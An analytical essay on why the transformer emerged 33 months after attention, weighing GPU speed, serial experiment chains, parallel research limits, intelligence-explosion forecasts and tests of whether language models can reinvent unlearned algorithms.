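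This supports the view that the transformer depends on scale, but offers little support for the hardware explanation. The eightfold gap appears with transformers trained on around 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which a K40 could do in under five minutes at its sustained speed. The fitted curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOPs, which would take a K40 a few seconds and is far below anything the group tested. A P100 is 2.6 times as fast as a K40, which for two runs of the same length raises the gap by a factor of 2.6 to the power 0.28, or 1.3. An increase from eightfold to tenfold would hardly explain why an advantage that went unseen in 2014 became obvious in 2017.

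The direction of these gaps is more certain than their size. Gundlach and colleagues warn that they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and that a better search over settings might narrow the difference. They used a one-layer LSTM, because two layers did worse, and backpropagated through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could attend to 128. They also left out the GRU and newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM, so the result applies to the classic LSTM, not to recurrent models in general. Their transformer had modern parts, but putting back four older ones, including sine-wave positions and normalisation after each layer, reduced its efficiency by only a factor of 1.3.

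The 29 and the 77 also don't carry over to translation. The LSTM behind them has no attention, so all its information about earlier text has to pass through its state. Translation LSTMs had been able to attend to the whole source sentence since 2014, and sentences are short. These differences probably explain why Chen and colleagues found a factor of about two for translation, while the factor for language models is eight or more.

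However, a small gap is easier to miss. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that with enough compute even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM, so finding the design takes less skill as budgets grow. At the scale of 2014, a group would have needed to build it well. But so did the Google team in 2017, whose first self-attention models were no better than LSTMs until Shazeer rewrote the code. Even the budgets of 2017 were not large enough for a badly built transformer to beat an LSTM at translation.

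### The runs before the final one

All of this concerns a design that someone already has. Finding it took many runs, and here the older chips would have hurt.

The base model and the variants that Vaswani and colleagues report amount to 19 training runs of roughly the same size, which would take about 24 days on one machine with eight K40s. Far more runs went unreported. In the months before the submission deadline, a K40 machine could have trained 107 base models, while a P100 machine could have trained 276. A team that needed all 276 could have used three K40 machines, if it had them.

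Google had enough GPU time in 2014 to run the published transformer experiments. The ensemble of five LSTMs behind its best-known score that year took about 400 GPU-days. The 19 transformer runs would have taken about 195 on K40s, or about half as much.

A university with one K40, as Montreal might have had, would have needed more than six months for 19 runs of the base model. The same number of runs of the 28-million-weight version would have taken about twelve weeks, which is long for an internship but not for a doctorate.

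## How much of the interval could more researchers or faster thinking have saved?

Google could have run the published transformer experiments on the GPUs it had in 2014, so chips alone don't account for the thirty-three months. Faster thinking would have shortened the time people spent thinking. More researchers would have helped if there was work nobody had time to do, or if experiments could have run in parallel. Neither would have shortened a training run that had to finish before anyone could design the next one.

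### Who was working on it, and when

The interval divides roughly into four phases. The boundary between the last two is uncertain because Jakob Uszkoreit's lunch with Illia Polosukhin is dated only to 2016.

| Phase | Dates | Length | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention refined inside recurrent models | September 2014 to January 2016 | 16 months | Work on other designs |
| Self-attention on small tasks | January to June 2016 | 5 months | Mostly thinking and writing |
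| The idea without a team | June 2016 to the lunch | 1 to 7 months | Looking for collaborators |
| The project | The lunch to June 2017 | 5 to 11 months | Design, coding and short runs |

During the first 16 months, translation researchers waited for training runs, since a good model took five to ten days to train. But these were recurrent models, which were not steps towards the transformer. The nearest thing to such a step was the memory network that Sukhbaatar and colleagues published in March 2015, and there is no record of anyone trying it on translation. Uszkoreit may already have had the idea of self-attention, but he published no experiment until 2016.

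The five months between the Edinburgh reading model and Google's entailment model seem to have been spent mostly on thinking. The Google network had fewer than 600,000 weights outside its word vectors, so training probably didn't delay the work. After that, no team took up the idea until the lunch. Once the project began, slow training runs were a minor problem, and the plateau before Noam Shazeer joined had more to do with skill than with GPUs.

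On this reading, nobody was building a translation model out of self-attention for 17 to 23 of the 33 months, not counting the five months of small tasks. But failed experiments rarely become papers. If a few groups tried such a model in 2015, saw it fail to train and dropped it, experiments took up some of those months.

### What had to come first

Many of the transformer's parts could be developed independently. The Edinburgh group didn't need residual connections to split words into pieces, and Microsoft's image researchers didn't need attention to invent residual connections. Separate groups could also have found extra attention heads and the feed-forward part at the same time, since both improved Domhan's recurrent networks. A group could have measured both gains in 2015 without thinking of dropping the LSTM.

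Researchers could discover other things, such as the learning rate's need for a warm-up and the best number of layers, only once they had a deep stack of self-attention layers that trained badly. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is an intermediate case, because the problem it solves had already appeared in the recurrent models of Britz and colleagues.

Some steps in the interval had to happen one after another, but a larger body of work could overlap, and most of it did. More researchers could not have cut the interval below the time the sequential steps required.

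### The shortest chain, priced in 2014

Suppose a group started in September 2014 with a working attention model and one machine with eight K40s. Suppose it also had residual connections and some way of keeping the network's numbers in range, though both actually arrived later or in cruder form. A recurrent network would take ten days to train, as Google's LSTM did that year. A base transformer would take 3.6 days to train until its scores stopped rising, and a big one would take nine.

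| Step | Why it waits for the step before | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention encoder with a recurrent decoder | Needs an attention model that already translates | 10 |
| The same encoder, six layers deep | Needs one layer that works | 10 |
| Masked self-attention in the decoder | Needs a sound encoder, or a failure could come from either half | 3.6 |
| Several heads and scaled dot products | Repairs weaknesses in the all-attention model | 3.6 |
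| Warm-up, dropout and other training settings | The best settings depend on the layout | 3.6 |
| Full-size run | Needs a settled design | 9 |

The total is about 40 days, or 4% of the interval. A laboratory with a single K40 would have needed up to eight times as long, around ten and a half months, but that is still only a third of the interval.

This chain assumes that researchers already know what they are trying to build, that every step succeeds the first time, and that no time goes to alternatives such as convolutions. The steps could also be divided differently, for example by adding several attention heads to the first encoder. But the minimum time would have to be about twenty-five times longer to explain the delay, and no rearrangement of the six steps would make it that long.

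### Ten attempts, or a hundred

Suppose instead that each step takes $n$ attempts and only the last one works. Researchers can usually reject a bad design before it finishes training, and 1.5 days is a fair guess at how long that takes. If $t_i$ is the full training time of step $i$ and the group has $m$ machines, the chain takes

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \Big[\, t_i + 1.5\,\big(\lceil n/m \rceil - 1\big) \Big] \text{ days}$$

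where $\lceil n/m \rceil$ is the number of rounds it takes to get through all the attempts. Here are the results in months, with a column for a group that lets even its failures run to the end:

| Attempts per step | Total runs | One machine, every run finished | One machine, failures stopped early | Ten machines, failures stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 60 | 13 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
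| 100 | 600 | 131 | 31 | 4.0 |

At a hundred attempts per step, or six hundred runs in all, one machine takes 31 months, almost exactly the length of the interval. This is the closest the calculation comes to supporting the view that experiments set the pace, but the match is a coincidence. Six hundred runs is roughly the scale of the whole survey by Britz and colleagues, and there is no record of anyone making that many attempts at self-attention before 2017.

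The last column also assumes that the attempts are separate guesses, which a group can make all at once. If each attempt depends on what went wrong in the one before, the other nine machines sit idle and the estimate goes back to 4 or 31 months. Real research is somewhere in between. For example, a group can learn something from a masking bug, but it learns no more from running the same bug on ten machines than on one.

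Judgement has a large effect in this table. A researcher who finds the working version in ten attempts instead of a hundred saves 27 months on a single machine. Shazeer's arrival in 2017 may be an example of this.

### Faster thinkers, or more of them

The chain so far leaves out time for thinking and programming. By Cho's account, Bahdanau's attention took three or four days to go from a sketch to a working version, and two weeks per step seems generous for something harder. That adds 2.8 months, bringing the chain to 6.8 months with ten attempts per step on one machine. Thinking ten times faster would cut this to 4.3 months, and nine more machines would cut it to 4.1. Each would save less than three months, far less than starting earlier could have saved.

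How much earlier the transformer could have appeared depends on what the extra researchers would have had to wait for. A new team that began in December 2015, when residual connections were public, and took 6.8 months would have finished around July 2016, eleven months ahead of Vaswani and colleagues. A team that began in September 2014 and needed twice as long, because it had to work out its own way of training deep stacks, would have finished about 19 months ahead. Both estimates assume that somebody would have put a team on an idea that most researchers doubted.

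Speeding up the whole field would also have shortened the recurrent work. Estimating the time saved requires guessing how much of each phase researchers spent waiting for training runs. The lengths used here for the last two phases are the midpoints of their ranges.

| Phase | Months | Guess at months spent waiting | Months with tenfold faster thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention inside recurrent models | 16 | 8 | 8.8 |
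| Self-attention on small tasks | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| The idea without a team | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The project | 8 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 33 | 11 | 13.2 |

Most of the uncertainty is in the first row. If waiting took up 4 of those 16 months, the total falls to about 10 months, and if it took up 12, the total rises to about 17. So a field that thought ten times faster but used the same chips and took the same route might have saved 16 to 23 months. A field that thought better could have saved more by skipping some of the recurrent runs. The third row assumes that persuading colleagues speeds up too, which is doubtful if only a few people think faster.

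### What near-simultaneous work says about extra researchers

Three groups published attention-like mechanisms within about seven weeks in late 2014. Without the Montreal group, the softmax followed by a weighted average would still have been published by October, though perhaps not in a translation system. A fourth group would have brought that formula forward by a few weeks at most.

ConvS2S came out five weeks before the transformer and shows that another company could assemble most of the transformer's parts other than self-attention by spring 2017. It doesn't show how close anyone else was to self-attention, so it is weaker evidence than its date suggests.

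Extra researchers would have helped only if they had tried something different. The new translation designs of October and November 2016 were all built on convolution, and the survey by Britz and colleagues covered only recurrent models. Twice as many people with the same training and opinions would quite likely have produced more convolutional models and more surveying of recurrent ones. Getting the transformer earlier would have required a few people to bet on an unpopular idea sooner, and it's hard to say how many more researchers the field would have needed before some of them did.

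### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Economists usually treat this as a question about returns to research effort. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) is the most direct recent treatment. Phil Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

He starts from a difference between goods and ideas. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one. Two research teams that do identical work produce one set of results, because a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore speed up progress only if people can divide the research into different tasks, do them at the same time and put the results together. He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". Write $R$ for raw research inputs, such as researchers and computers,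 and $P$ for the amount that current tools can put to use at once. His claim is then that

$$\text{effective research} = \min(R, P)$$

Trammell's example is a robot factory. Its productivity won't double in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the team, because people have to find improvements, build them and test them, usually over several rounds. A simulator good enough to test many changes at once would raise $P$.

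He sees two separate bottlenecks in AI research. The first, which he calls serial depth, arises because some training computations must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or similar advances shorten each experiment. The 2014 chain is an example. With ten attempts per step, an eleventh machine saves no time, but chips as fast as the P100 would cut the 40 days to about 15. The second bottleneck is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread out over promising directions.

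The argument matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a simple economic model that focuses on how this feedback loop speeds up progress and how the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. It measures past research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. Trammell objects that standard models of this type let any number of researchers work in parallel.

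He works through what happens without that assumption. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the usual forecast stands. If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing it to keep rising.

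Trammell thinks, though, that in the past a shortage of research inputs was usually the tighter limit. AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same weights and context and share code and experiment logs. This could produce a large one-time jump. He says nobody has studied the key quantity much, and the limits may not delay an explosion at all.

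Translation between 2014 and 2017 fits Trammell's coordination bottleneck better than his serial one. Forty days of dependent runs is too short to have held up the field, and there were enough researchers and GPUs, at least at Google, but nearly all of them were working on something else. Having many AI researchers would fix that only if they disagreed with each other. Trammell points out that copies of one model share their biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. Similarly, a thousand copies of an AI researcher who agreed with the translation field of 2015 would have worked on LSTMs.

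### What a single case can support

Suppose researchers find designs like the transformer at random times, at a steady average rate. A single wait of 33 months is then compatible, at 90% confidence, with an average wait of anything from 11 months to more than 50 years. A forecaster therefore can't tell from this one case whether twice as many researchers would have halved the wait.

Translation was also well suited to quick experiments. A run took only days, so the chain of dependent steps adds up to a short time. When an idea can be tested only in a three-month run, six dependent steps take a year and a half, however many AI researchers are available to plan them.

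The history is more useful for checking claims that some step was impossible to speed up. The 33-month wait for self-attention in translation could have been shorter, so it is not good evidence that serial experiments will hold AI systems back.

### Newer evidence on chains and parallel search

There doesn't seem to be a published study that traces which advances in deep learning had to wait for which others. The closest is by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It analysed the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time, and sorted the improvements by where the ideas came from. Training became 31 times faster. Ideas imported from elsewhere gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6. Because these factors multiply, it is fair to divide the credit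 by logarithm, which gives imported ideas about 55% of the gain and invented ones about 14%.

Most of the transformer's parts also came from elsewhere. This suggests that plenty of progress comes from work that other people can do at the same time, but some imported ideas may have become useful only after an earlier record. Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR describes the agents' contributions so far as relatively shallow.

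Trammell proposes an experiment on the same task. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to speed up NanoGPT training, and record when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. They would also have to separate that effect from improvements becoming harder to find.

Automated tuning offers a small test of running more experiments at once. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch system had one agent improving code along a single path, according to Fortune (2026), and Karpathy wants the next version to use many agents in parallel. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented computers, gave an agent 16 GPUs. The agent ran grids of 10 to 13 experiments at a time and reached the same best loss nine times faster than a simulated one-at-a-time search. Testing combinations of settings also revealed interactions that changing one at a time would miss.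 If the speedup fell short of 16 only because some steps had to run one after another, about 5% of the work was serial, and no number of GPUs would have made it more than about 19 times faster. This is a vendor's account of tuning a small model that already worked, so it's an optimistic case.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, built a mathematical model for the US Air Force around the finding that running rival projects in parallel may be most efficient in the early, cheap stages of development. Machine translation was at such a stage in 2015. Training a small self-attention network on a few hundred thousand sentence pairs cost very little compared with the ten-day runs that Google was already paying for.

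### Could a model without later knowledge find it?

A direct test would be to give a model everything researchers knew in September 2014 and nothing later, and see whether it designs a transformer. Nobody appears to have published such a test for attention or the transformer. In 2025, *Unlearning as Ablation* proposed the general method of removing a result from a trained model, along with whatever would let the model recall it, and checking whether the model can derive it again.

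*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) presents the method as appealing because a success would have to come from reasoning and not from memory.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a version of this on 20 classic algorithms. They judged it too expensive to train a model on data without the algorithms, so they trained three existing models, of 4 to 12 billion weights, to stop recalling one algorithm at a time. Each model then got a programming problem that needed the missing algorithm, with a time limit too tight for slower methods. It could run code, submit solutions and get feedback on its failures. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm.

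For 9 of the 20 algorithms, all three models failed on every attempt without hints. They recovered Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm in 56%, 9% and 88% of attempts, but never recovered Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices. With step-by-step hints, the largest model recovered Strassen's method 88% of the time, so it could carry out the idea but not find it on its own. Extra rounds of feedback kept the models reasoning for longer and raised their success rates, but in the group's comparison the feedback did not help them recover any additional algorithms.

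For those nine algorithms, 128 attempts by near-identical researchers did no better than one, and a hint about the direction sometimes helped more than persistence. The translation record suggests something similar about a field whose members mostly agreed. But these are small models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest ones. The unlearning was also incomplete, so the models may have partly remembered the algorithms they recovered. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their recovery rates as a rough upper bound.

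The task was also easier in an important way than the one researchers faced in 2014, because each model got a precise problem, a speed target and a test that returned results almost immediately. Nobody had told translation researchers that their problem was the LSTM, and any who guessed it would have waited days to learn whether they were right.
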